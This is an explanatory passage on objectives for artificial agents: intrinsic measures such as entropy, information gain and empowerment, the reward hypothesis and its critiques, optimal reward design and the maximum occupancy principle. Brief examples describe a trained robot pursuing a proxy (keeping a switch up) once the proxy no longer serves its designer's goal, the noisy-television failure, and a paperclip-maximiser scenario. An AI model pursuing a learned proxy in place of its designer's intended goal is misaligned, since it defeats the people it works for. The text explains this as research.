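# Intrinsic Motivation and Task Rewards as Objectives for Artificial Agents

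## What it means for an agent to have an objective

An artificial agent is a computer program, or a robot controlled by one, that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Most methods for building an agent need an objective, a quantity that training pushes the agent's behaviour to increase. The objective can be a task reward, a number the designer assigns to each outcome of a particular task, such as 1 for winning a game of chess and 0 for losing. It can also be intrinsic, meaning that a program calculates it from the agent's own experience without reference to a particular task. An intrinsic objective might measure how much the agent has learned, or how strongly its actions affect what it senses next. Work on such objectives is called intrinsic motivation, a term computer scientists took from psychology.

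### States, actions, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent improves by trial and error. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard setup, in which time passes in discrete steps. At each step, the agent's surroundings are in some state, meaning everything about them that affects what happens next. The agent receives an input, such as a camera image, which may show only part of that state. It then takes an action, which influences the next state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy can be random, such as turning left at a particular junction 70% of the time.

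Rewards come from a component that Barto calls the critic. The critic gives each state a number, called the reward signal, and the mapping from states to numbers is the reward function. A signal of zero means no reward, and in many problems the signal is almost always zero until the agent has finished a long sequence of actions.

What the agent tries to increase is reward over the future as a whole, which may require giving up some now to get more later. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the usual objective as

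$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the ways events might unfold under that policy. The discount factor $\gamma$ is greater than 0 and at most 1, and values below 1 give later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now.

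The formula does not restrict where $r_t$ comes from. Barto considers this an advantage because one learning algorithm can then serve very different purposes. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward signal based on changes in the agent's prediction errors, which rewards the agent for improving its predictions rather than for predicting correctly. Ordinary reward learning then produces something like curiosity. The separate claim that every goal fits the formula is known as the reward hypothesis.

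### Where the psychological terms come from

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull traced all behaviour to a few primary drives: hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. He held that animals learn to work for anything else only because it regularly comes before the relief of one of these drives, a process psychologists call secondary reinforcement.

Animals repeatedly behaved in ways that did not fit the theory. Barto lists hungry rats that would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, rats that crossed electrified grids to reach somewhere new, and monkeys that pressed a bar to look out of a window. The term "intrinsic motivation" seems to date from a 1950 study by Harry Harlow, whose rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no explicit reward.

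A follower of Hull could reply that exploration had led to food in the past and so had become a secondary reward. There are two good reasons to doubt this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn the association. Also, a secondary reward stops working unless the primary reward keeps following it, but the chance to explore continues to motivate animals even when no primary reward follows.

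Some psychologists added drives for curiosity, manipulation and activity to Hull's list. Robert White argued in 1959 that exploration was too unlike Hull's drives to be counted among them, since it satisfies no bodily need and has no clear point of completion. He proposed a general urge towards competence, meaning effective interaction with one's environment. Daniel Berlyne looked at what makes a situation interesting, and pointed to novelty, surprise and complexity, all of them most attractive in moderate amounts. Among the formulas below, empowerment resembles White's competence, while input entropy and information gain are closer to Berlyne's factors.

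Barto adopts Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's definition, in which extrinsic motivation means acting for some externally supplied reward and intrinsic motivation means "doing something because it is inherently interesting or enjoyable". The distinction is between reasons for acting, so two people can paint the same picture with different motivations, one for the fee and one for pleasure. It does not carry over easily to machines, because standard reinforcement learning has no term for pleasure. For that reason, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) returned to the psychological theories in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* and drew from them a typology of computational methods.

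### Inside or outside, one task or any

Barto argues that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards cannot be distinguished by whether they come from outside or inside the agent. The "agent" of reinforcement learning corresponds only to the part of an animal that learns from reward, and its "environment" includes the rest of the body. The critic, which produces the reward signal, is part of the nervous system. On this account, every reward signal an animal gets arises inside it, including those set off by food or praise. Barto, Singh and Lewis add in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that most reward signals depend on both internal and external factors. The reward from food depends on how full the animal is, and a curiosity signal depends on an outside event and on what the animal expected.

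Belikov gives a more careful definition, in which a reward is intrinsic if the program computes it only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, with no access to hidden properties of the environment. This is still too broad for the present purpose. For example, a program could use the score shown on a video game's screen as reward. This would require no hidden information, but the agent would still be pursuing one particular task.

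In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) look for intrinsic objectives, which do not depend on a specific task and apply in any unknown environment. One of their test environments, a version of the game Minecraft, rewards the player for collecting blocks of wood. That reward is useless in a world without trees, but the variety of the player's images can be measured whether or not there are trees. This is the sense of "intrinsic objective" that matters for comparing ways of building agents.

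Whether a reward signal concerns a specific task or need is a separate question from whether it comes from inside the agent or whether a psychologist would call it intrinsic. A robot's low-battery signal arises inside the robot but concerns one specific need. If a visitor claps whenever the robot finds something new, the signal comes from outside and a psychologist would call it extrinsic, yet it isn't tied to any task. Barto doubts that there is a clean line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards and prefers a continuum. His reasons are evolutionary, and they bear on whether an intrinsic objective is just another reward.

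### What training increases and what the agent pursues

Training an agent on an objective does not guarantee that the agent will pursue it. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 whenever a lamp is lit. The learning algorithm strengthens the choices that lead to reward and produces a policy, a rule that maps inputs to actions. This policy need not represent lamps or reward. If the lamp was lit exactly when the switch was up, then "light the lamp" and "keep the switch up" earned the same score throughout training, so the training record cannot distinguish them. If an electrician later reverses the wiring, a robot that has stopped learning may keep pushing the switch up, even though this now turns the lamp off.

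Evolution offers a partial parallel, which Barto and colleagues simulated. Their agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box may hold food, but the food escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent has to open a box and eat on the next step. The researchers measured an agent's fitness by the food it ate over its life. The agent learned from a separate reward function rather than from its fitness score, and the researchers tried 54,000 reward functions to find the one whose learners ended up fittest.

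In one version of the experiment, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000. A reward function that simply copied fitness would distinguish only whether the agent had just eaten, and the best of these gave 0.5 if it had and −0.01 otherwise. The best reward function overall also distinguished between states in which the agent was hungry, giving −0.01 if a box was just opening and −0.05 if not. That small difference made the agent play with the boxes during the first 10,000 steps. By the time food appeared, it already knew how to reach and open them, and it ate more over its lifetime than agents that learned from a copy of fitness.

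The measure used to select an agent can therefore differ from the signal it learns from, and here the difference was useful. This case only loosely resembles the robot's, because the researchers searched for their reward function deliberately, while the robot's habit with the switch was an accident of what its training included. According to Barto, a reward function is also only part of what drives an agent, which may have built-in behaviours, or several components that optimise different things and need some mechanism to settle conflicts.

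An objective can also be used just to measure behaviour. Matusch and colleagues compute intrinsic objectives from recordings of agents, including agents that were not trained on those objectives. A high score describes what an agent did, but it does not show what the agent's training rewarded or what the agent would do in a new situation.

### The formulas

The intrinsic objectives that matter most here come from information theory. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega et al., 2020) collects the basic definitions. The versions below use sums, for discrete variables.

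The **entropy** of an uncertain quantity $x$ is

$$H[x] = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$$

The entropy of $x$ is the average surprise at learning its value, where rarer values count as more surprising. It is zero when one value is certain and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when $n$ values are equally likely. Entropy is measured in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with the base-2 logarithm. A fair coin has an entropy of $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. The conditional entropy $H[x \mid y]$ is the average uncertainty about $x$ that remains once $y$ is known.

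**Mutual information** is the difference between the two:

$$I[x;y] = H[x] - H[x \mid y]$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing $y$ reduces uncertainty about $x$. It is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when $x$ and $y$ are independent.

The **KL divergence**, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions over the same values:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, \tau] = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{\tau(x)}$$

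The divergence measures how far $p$ is from $\tau$, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Suppose a lamp is lit half the time and someone wants it lit nine tenths of the time. The divergence of the actual distribution from the desired one is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.37 nats, so unlike an ordinary distance, the divergence depends on their order.

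**Input entropy** is the first formula applied to what an agent senses:

$$H_\pi[x] = -\sum_x p_\pi(x)\ln p_\pi(x)$$

where $p_\pi(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ under policy $\pi$. It is high when the agent meets many different inputs and meets them about equally often.

**Information gain** concerns something the agent does not know, $z$, such as the rules of its environment:

$$I[z;x] = H[z] - H[z \mid x]$$

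Expected information gain is how much an input $x$ is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty about $z$. Once the input has arrived, the information gain is the KL divergence of the agent's new belief about $z$ from its old one.

**Empowerment** concerns the influence of actions. Belikov gives the one-step definition as

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I[a; s' \mid s]$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the state that follows. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action could carry into what comes next. When the agent cannot see the whole state, its next input takes the place of $s'$. The maximum runs over all ways of choosing actions, so this quantity belongs to the situation and does not depend on the agent's actual policy. Hafner and colleagues call it potential empowerment, with the gloss "keep your options open". Without the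 maximum, and with the agent's own policy in place of the best one, the formula gives realised empowerment, or "use your options". Matusch and colleagues measure the realised kind.

One step can be too short a horizon for measuring empowerment. Belikov describes an environment in which the agent makes two binary choices and then sees a 1 if they differed and a 0 if they matched. If the agent chooses at random, neither choice alone helps predict the result, so one-step empowerment is zero for each. The two choices together determine the result, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

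### Three rooms

A small example shows how much these measures can differ. In Room A, a screen turns black or white at random every second, and the agent already knows that the odds are even. Room B has a closed box containing one card, which is equally likely to be black or white, and the only action is to look. Room C has a lamp and a switch, and the agent knows exactly what the switch does. The relevant input is the colour of the screen in Room A, the colour of the card in Room B and the light of the lamp in Room C. All figures are in nats, for one step.

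| Room | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, random screen | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| B, before looking | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| B, after looking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, random use of the switch | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Each room starts with two equally likely inputs, so input entropy is $\ln 2$ in every room and can't be used to distinguish them. In Room B, this is the agent's uncertainty before it looks. Repeated looks there always show the same colour, so input entropy computed afterwards from a recording of them would be zero.

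An agent seeking information gain would look at the card rather than watch the screen in Room A. Looking reduces its uncertainty about the card from 0.69 nats to zero, so a second look adds nothing. The screen's next colour is always unpredictable, but seeing it teaches the agent nothing lasting, because the agent already knows the odds.

That zero depends on the agent already knowing the odds and, even more, on the choice of $z$. If the agent began with no idea of the odds, and thought every possible probability of white equally likely, its first glance at the screen would bring an expected gain of about 0.19 nats, and later glances would bring less and less. As for $z$, Belikov calculates that when the unknown is the result of each throw of a fair die, the gain is $\ln 6$, or 1.79 nats, every time. Similarly, an agent that treated the screen's current colour as the unknown would gain 0.69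 nats a second in Room A indefinitely. Information gain therefore distinguishes learning from watching noise only if $z$ is something that stays known once the agent has learned it.

Empowerment is zero in Room A because no action affects the screen, and zero in Room B because the agent has only one action and so no choice to make. In Room C the agent can flip the switch or leave it alone, and the state of the lamp afterwards shows which it did. Potential empowerment there is 0.69 whatever the agent does. Realised empowerment depends on the policy. It is 0.69 when the agent flips the switch half the time, 0.33 when it flips the switch nine times in ten, and zero when it never does.

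An agent that could choose its room would therefore behave differently under each objective. An agent maximizing information gain would visit the card once and then have no reason to be in any of the three rooms. One maximizing empowerment would stay by the lamp. One maximizing input entropy could stay in front of the random screen indefinitely, a failure researchers call the noisy-television problem. A task reward could send the agent to any room, since the designer can reward white screens, an opened box or a lit lamp.

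Researchers disagree about which kind of objective to start from. Some hold that reward can express any goal, so an agent needs no separate objectives for curiosity or other intrinsic motivations. Others start with intrinsic motivation and expect capable behaviour to emerge from objectives that specify no task. Hafner and colleagues place task rewards and intrinsic objectives on one spectrum, from narrow rewards to general information seeking.

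## The view that reward is enough to state any goal

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, proposed that we can treat "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, and a scalar is a single number. If this claim, known as the reward hypothesis, is true, any goal, from winning at chess to running a hospital well, can be expressed as a rule for assigning rewards, and pursuing the goal means making the total reward as large as possible on average.

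The hypothesis concerns only how to state a goal. It could be true even if designers rarely found the right numbers, or if agents failed to learn from them. In the 2021 paper "Reward is enough", Sutton made a stronger claim with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. They argued that intelligence and its abilities, such as perception, language and social understanding, serve to maximise reward, and that an agent maximising reward could therefore become generally intelligent. One of their examples, which Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Scalar reward is not enough*, is a squirrel whose reward might be the time it survives. To survive longer, the squirrel has to find food, remember where it stored the food and notice predators, though it gets no separate reward for these skills.

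The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which connects the two claims. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if McCarthy was right about intelligence and Sutton was right about goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the stronger claim so vague that it is almost meaningless, and complained that the paper repeatedly asserted it instead of giving specific evidence. This complaint has some force, because almost any ability is useful for some reward in some environment, so it is easy to explain an ability this way after the fact. A real test would require specifying the reward and the environment in advance and predicting which abilities will appear.

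Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, restate the idea more cautiously. They mainly criticize rewards based on human "prejudgement", where an expert rates an agent's action before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent that learns from such ratings can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened. For a cake recipe, the reward could be a taste rating from someone who ate the cake, rather than an expert's guess from reading the recipe. Exam results, heart rate and carbon dioxide levels could also serve as grounded rewards.

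They repeat the argument that a single such signal might be enough for broad intelligence, but accept that a user doesn't seem able to steer an agent devoted to one signal. To solve this, they propose making the reward function a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. That number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user asks to get fitter, or on exam results if the user asks to learn Spanish. The network then gradually adjusts based on the user's reported satisfaction. The reward is still a single number, but the function that produces it is no longer fixed. The proposal leaves open how well the network would translate a vague request into measurements.

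### Which goals a reward can express

Bowling and colleagues ask what conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They call a sequence of observations and actions a history. Because chance affects which history occurs, they define a goal as a ranking of lotteries, which assign a probability to each history. A reward function expresses the goal if both rank policies in the same order.

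Four of the five conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. A ranking of lotteries meets these four exactly when some utility function assigns each outcome a number such that the higher-ranked of two lotteries always has the higher average.

**Completeness** requires that, for every pair of lotteries, either one is preferred or the two are ranked equally, as when someone is equally happy with an apple or a banana. It rules out pairs that cannot be compared, as some philosophers think justice and mercy cannot.

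**Transitivity** rules out cyclic preferences. A household robot that ranks tea above coffee, coffee above juice and juice above tea has no consistent goal, and no set of numbers could match its ranking, because the number for tea would have to be larger than itself.

**Independence** is more demanding. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and must choose one of two coins with the same bias to flip. On heads, they get an apple with the first coin or a banana with the second. On tails, they get chocolate with either coin. Independence requires them to choose the first coin, whatever the bias.

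Goals that limit an average can break this condition, as Bowling and colleagues show. Suppose a taxi firm wants as many fares as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A brings 10 fares for 10 units, and Plan B brings 20 fares for 12 units. The firm must choose Plan A because Plan B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the taxi goes out. Plan A then averages 5 fares for 5 units, and Plan B averages 10 fares for 6 units. Both are within the limit, so the firm prefers Plan B. Adding the same chance of a parked day to both plans has reversed the firm's preference, and no utility function can represent preferences that reverse in this way.

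**Continuity** requires that if an on-time arrival is better than a late one, and a late one is better than a crash, then some gamble between arriving on time and crashing is exactly as good as arriving late for certain. A designer who gives safety absolute priority would reject every such gamble, however small the chance of a crash, and no reward can express that preference. If arriving on time is worth 1, arriving late 0 and crashing −1,000,000, the taxi will still accept a crash risk of just under one in a million to be on time. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never brings it to zero.

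These four conditions already guarantee one kind of reward, in which the agent receives at each step the amount by which that step raised the utility of its whole history. But computing this reward might require remembering that history perfectly. Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step.

The fifth condition, **temporal γ-indifference**, closes this gap. It amounts to requiring that the utility of a history has the form

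$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$. The first step adds a fixed reward $r(t)$ and multiplies the value of everything afterwards by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, whatever comes afterwards. The constant discount factor in the usual formula for reward is a special case. When the factor is always 1, the condition says something simple about delays. Suppose a coin decides between a holiday and a tax audit, and a dull hour has to come before one of them. The agent must not care which of the two it precedes.

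This condition fails when the value of an action depends on what the agent did earlier. Suppose a robot should serve tea at one of two meetings and coffee at the other, in either order. The better drink at the second meeting is the one it didn't serve at the first. In the formula, a positive factor cannot change the ranking of what follows, so the robot would have to prefer the same second drink whichever it served first. If the factor is zero, the second drink doesn't matter. No Markov reward therefore fits the goal unless the designer adds a record of the first drink to the robot's state, which makes "coffee after tea" and "coffee after coffee" different events.

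Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable Markov reward exists exactly when all five conditions hold. They also give an efficient procedure for constructing the reward from the preferences, and show that the reward is unique apart from its scale. Their work builds on *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022), which starts from the rule that an agent should be able to ignore the past when it compares futures. That rule yields a reward and a multiplier for each step. A plain sum of rewards, with no multiplier, requires a stronger condition.

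Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal is also restrictive because it requires policies that produce the same histories to rank equally. Suppose a designer wants a robot guard that would refuse a bribe, but nobody ever offers it one. A guard that would have accepted a bribe produces the same history, so this framework cannot express the designer's preference for the first guard.

### Several goals at once

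The theorem doesn't establish whether people's real goals meet its conditions. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate conclude that some do not. They prove that no scalar Markov reward can express three classes of tasks: those with multiple objectives, those where the agent should avoid risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. This is compatible with Bowling and colleagues' theorem, since a task that no such reward can express must break at least one of the theorem's conditions. Researchers still dispute whether a sensible goal may break them, and how often a designer could restore them by describing the situation more fully.

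Vamplew and colleagues object that agents may have multiple objectives. "Reward is enough" argues that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but weighted sums are known to exclude some balanced options. Suppose a kitchen robot can cook one of three meals, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for health and taste. If health has weight $w$ and taste has weight $1-w$, the meals are worth $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the two extreme meals is always worth at least 5, so no weighting selects the balanced meal, even though many people would choose it.

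No weighted sum of the two scores would make the robot cook the balanced meal, but a reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The designer could reward the robot with the lower of the two scores. The three meals would then earn 0, 0 and 4, and the robot would cook the balanced one. A designer who cares about the lower of the weekly totals can give that number as the reward at the end of the week, as long as the robot keeps a record of past meals.

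The single number fails only if the designer cares about averages over chance. Suppose the aim is to maximise the lower of the two *expected* scores. Each extreme meal on its own is worth 0, but tossing a coin between them gives an expected 5 for each score, which beats the balanced meal's 4. Expected reward can't rank the coin toss above both extreme meals, because the toss's expected reward lies between the rewards of the two meals. Some real goals may have this form. For example, many people think a lottery that gives each patient an equal chance of getting a scarce medicine is better than handing the medicine to one of them.

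"Reward is enough" also lists risk-averse utilities among the things a scalar can represent, which is true of one kind of risk aversion. An agent that values its total winnings at their square root prefers a certain 4, worth 2, to an even chance of 0 or 9, worth 1.5, and breaks none of the first four conditions. An agent that instead subtracts twice the variance from its expected winnings violates independence. In this case the violation looks like a fault in the objective, because the agent would turn down a free ticket for an even chance of 2 or 0, which it values at $1 - 2 = -1$.

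However, people break independence in a way that is harder to dismiss in a problem that the economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953. In the dollar version, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These choices conflict with independence because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each. Bowling and colleagues respond that goals are distinct from the behaviour people show in pursuing them. This response is fair if people would correct their choices once they saw the conflict, but weaker for those who would stand by both.

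In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) concentrate on completeness. They question whether a walk on the beach and a breakfast can be measured on the same scale, or happiness and justice. A defender of reward could reply that an agent has to do something, so a designer who refuses to rank the options is in effect indifferent between them.

Slightly improving one option can distinguish indifference from incomparability. Suppose someone has no preference between the walk and the breakfast, and the cook adds a little jam. If the two were equal before, the person should now prefer the improved breakfast. If they still have no preference, they were not indifferent, and no pair of numbers describes their attitude. Abel and colleagues ask designers to be aware of what they give up by using reward and to consider other ways of describing goals, such as constraints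 and logical formulas, but they don't conclude that designers should abandon reward.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards are better for learning. Suppose a taxi earns 5 for a fare and loses 2 for energy. If energy became twice as expensive, an agent that sees both numbers could work out that the trip would be worth 1, but an agent that sees only the total of 3 could not. This is a good reason to show the agent the separate rewards, but it does not count against the reward hypothesis, because an agent can keep track of them and still choose according to a total.

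Their biological argument is less convincing. Vamplew and colleagues infer that no single signal could combine pain and hunger, because animals have to deal with pain at once but hunger can wait for hours. A single signal could depend on both, with a large immediate penalty for injury and a small one for hunger that grows as the hours pass. Their comparison of evolution with the animals it produces is more useful. Evolution selects for reproductive success alone, but animals pursue food, water, company and sex, so a simple measure can shape an agent that has many motives of its own.

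### Exploration bonuses

Someone who thinks that reward can state every goal still has to explain why an agent should be curious. The simplest explanation is that curiosity helps the agent find reward. An agent that learns only from task reward has nothing to learn from until it finds some. If the only reward is behind a door that opens after 20 correct choices between left and right, an agent choosing at random reaches it about once in a million attempts, and every failed attempt earns the same zero reward.

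An exploration bonus gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. The designer adds a second term to the task reward, and one common form is

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s_t)}}$$

where $N(s_t)$ is the number of times the agent has visited the current state and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first visit to a state earns 0.1, the hundredth earns 0.01 and the ten-thousandth earns 0.001. New places are attractive at first, and the agent works its way outwards from familiar ones. By the time it knows the area well, the bonus has almost disappeared, and a task reward of 1 dominates its choices.

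Sutton, the researcher behind the reward hypothesis, proposed an exploration bonus in 1991 that works something like curiosity, and Barto counts it as a form of intrinsic reward. Under that hypothesis, though, curiosity is only a means. A designer who already knew the best policy for the task would have no reason to include a bonus, and a bonus that never fades can do harm, as when an agent stays in front of a random screen instead of doing its task.

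### Choosing a reward for a learner

Intrinsic motivation has a larger role in work that Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto began in 2009. They separate two quantities that the phrase "the agent's reward" can run together. One is a fitness measure $F$, which scores the agent's whole life from the point of view of its designer or of evolution. The other is the reward function $R$ that the agent learns from. The **optimal reward problem** is to find the $R$ that produces the fittest learner:

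$$R^* = \arg\max_R \; \mathbb{E}[F(h)]$$

Here $h$ is the life history of an agent that learns from $R$, and the average is over the environments the agent might face. To solve the problem by brute force, a researcher takes each candidate $R$, lets agents learn from it for a lifetime in a sample of environments, and scores each life with $F$. The researcher then chooses the candidate with the highest average score.

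In the food-box experiment of Barto and colleagues, the two boxes could be in any two of the grid's four corners, which makes six environments. Internal walls forced the agent to find its way through gaps. An open box closed with probability 0.1 at each step, and a closed box refilled with food. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated future reward from each action in each state. It usually took the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

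When agents went without food for the first half of their lives, their play with the boxes could simply have been a way to use the empty time. A second version tests this explanation, because there closed boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. The winning reward function still differed from a copy of fitness:

| Situation | Best reward function | Best copy of fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
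| Just eaten, only one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

A half-open box is one the agent has just started to open. Opening a box added nothing to fitness but earned a clear reward. A meal also earned more reward when both boxes were open than when only one was, although each meal added one to fitness.

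These differences encouraged a better way of feeding. An open box closed after ten steps on average, and the trip between boxes was shorter on average, so in most of the environments an agent could eat more by running back and forth than by waiting at one box. Agents that learned from the best reward function ran back and forth, while those that learned from the best copy of fitness mostly stayed near one box until it closed. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more often, but these agents spent too little time eating.

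The reward function that copied fitness also contained a hidden exploration bonus. The agent's table of value estimates started close to zero, and each hungry step gave a slightly negative reward, so actions the agent had tried soon looked worse than ones it hadn't. Even the best reward function that gave exactly zero for hunger led to far fewer meals.

The experiment is limited evidence about play in general. The researchers let the reward depend on the state of the boxes, so the search could find that playing with boxes was useful but could not have produced an interest in anything else. They also chose the closing probability so that running between boxes would be advantageous. The experiment still shows why Barto and colleagues place intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on a continuum. The reward for eating is directly connected to fitness, while the reward for opening a box is connected less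 directly.

$R$ can usefully differ from $F$ because the learner is limited. Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis found in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) that a well-designed internal reward can compensate for an agent's limited computation. Suppose a robot is five steps from its charger, and $F$ counts arrivals at the charger. If the robot plans only two steps ahead, every plan it considers scores zero, and it has no reason to set off. An $R$ that also adds 0.1 for each step closer and subtracts 0.1 for each step away leads it straight to the charger. A robot that could plan five steps ahead would get there with $F$ alone. More generally, an agent that could always work out and follow the best policy for $F$ would gain nothing from a different reward, because no behaviour scores higher on $F$ than that policy.

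An agent can also come to favour something that neither $F$ nor $R$ rewards. The 2026 abstract *Towards a Unified Framework for Investigating Intrinsic Motivation in Artificial and Human Agents* describes neural networks that collect rewards in a grid with two rooms. The first room has little reward and contains an object. Visiting the object earns nothing but unlocks the second room, which has more reward. The object's position and identity change from trial to trial, so an agent can't learn to look for a particular thing in a particular place. Several kinds of network learned the task and became attracted to the object.

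The abstract calls this attraction an intrinsic preference, but it gives no numbers, and the behaviour it reports has another possible explanation. In this task, visiting the object always leads to more reward, so a network that visited it only for the reward would behave the same way. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing the trained networks where objects unlock nothing. If the attraction lasted, it would resemble the curiosity of animals that continue to explore without being fed for it, but it would still have a different origin from the play in the food-box experiment, where the reward function itself favoured opening boxes.

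The designer's goal and the agent's reward are therefore two things, and "reward is enough" can be a claim about either. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, illustrate the difference with a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Bowling and colleagues also separate the two, in a version of their theorem where the preferences belong to a designer who may observe more than the agent does. Alice can then use the theorem to determine whether some reward ranks Bob's possible policies as she does, but not whether Bob, with his limited time and memory, would learn best from that reward.

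Silver and Sutton's proposal has the same two levels. In a footnote they describe the user's feedback as the overall objective, which the system maximises by constructing an *intrinsic* reward function out of measured signals. They see a safety advantage in this, because people could correct a bad reward as its effects appeared, for example before a system told to make paperclips used up the Earth's resources. They admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. Under this proposal, the reward hypothesis can be true of what the designer wants while the agent learns from something quite different. Curiosity could even be the agent's only reward, if curious agents scored best on the designer's measure.

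## The view that intrinsic motivation comes first

Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) argue in the review *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* that the lasting objective is to keep acting and moving in varied ways. They count a train of thought as movement, as well as a walk. On their view, food, water and money matter because they allow an animal or a person to continue. This reverses the view that reward is the final aim, under which curiosity has to be useful for something else, such as finding more reward later. Kiefer (2025) describes the same reversal in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, where rewarding states become a means of staying alive to explore.

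### One objective above many goals

Moreno-Bote and colleagues arrange behaviour in three levels. The top level is a single objective that never changes. The next level consists of drives, temporary needs such as thirst that can compete with one another. Drives produce goals, which are plans with an end point, such as walking to the nearer of two wells. Once the animal has drunk, the goal is complete and the thirst goes away, but the objective remains and later produces new drives and goals.

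On this account, thirst is a warning that the animal is nearing a state in which it could no longer act. Muscle pain and fatigue may have evolved for a similar reason. An animal that only maximised variety would jerk its limbs about at random and damage its joints.

The authors argue for a single, permanent objective because multiple rewards that switch on and off lead to an infinite regress. If an animal has separate rewards for food, water and shelter, each active only some of the time, something has to determine which one is active. If that is a further reward, something has to determine when that reward applies, and so on. They call this the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, an imaginary little man in the head whose own behaviour would need another little man to explain it. A permanent objective avoids the regress because nothing has to switch it on.

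This is a good argument for having one standing objective, but that objective could just as well be a reward. A single reward signal can depend on several needs at once, as with pain and hunger, so the agent doesn't need a second reward function to choose between eating and drinking.

The paper gives two other reasons for rejecting a single reward. One is that the theory doesn't specify the reward function, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour, which is generally intractable. The other is that an agent maximising a fixed reward would end up repeating a few patterns. Most of the case depends on this second claim, which is easier to judge by comparing it with a precise alternative.

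### The maximum occupancy principle

The alternative that the review develops furthest comes from Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, a group that includes Moreno-Bote. Their maximum occupancy principle proposes that agents maximise the variety of their future sequences of actions and states. The value of being in state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is

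$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\alpha\, H[a_t \mid s_t] + \beta\, H[s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t]\big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

The first entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's action is in its current state. If the agent chooses among four actions with equal probability, this entropy is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 nats. The second entropy measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has acted. The weights satisfy $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta \ge 0$, and only their ratio affects the best policy. As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

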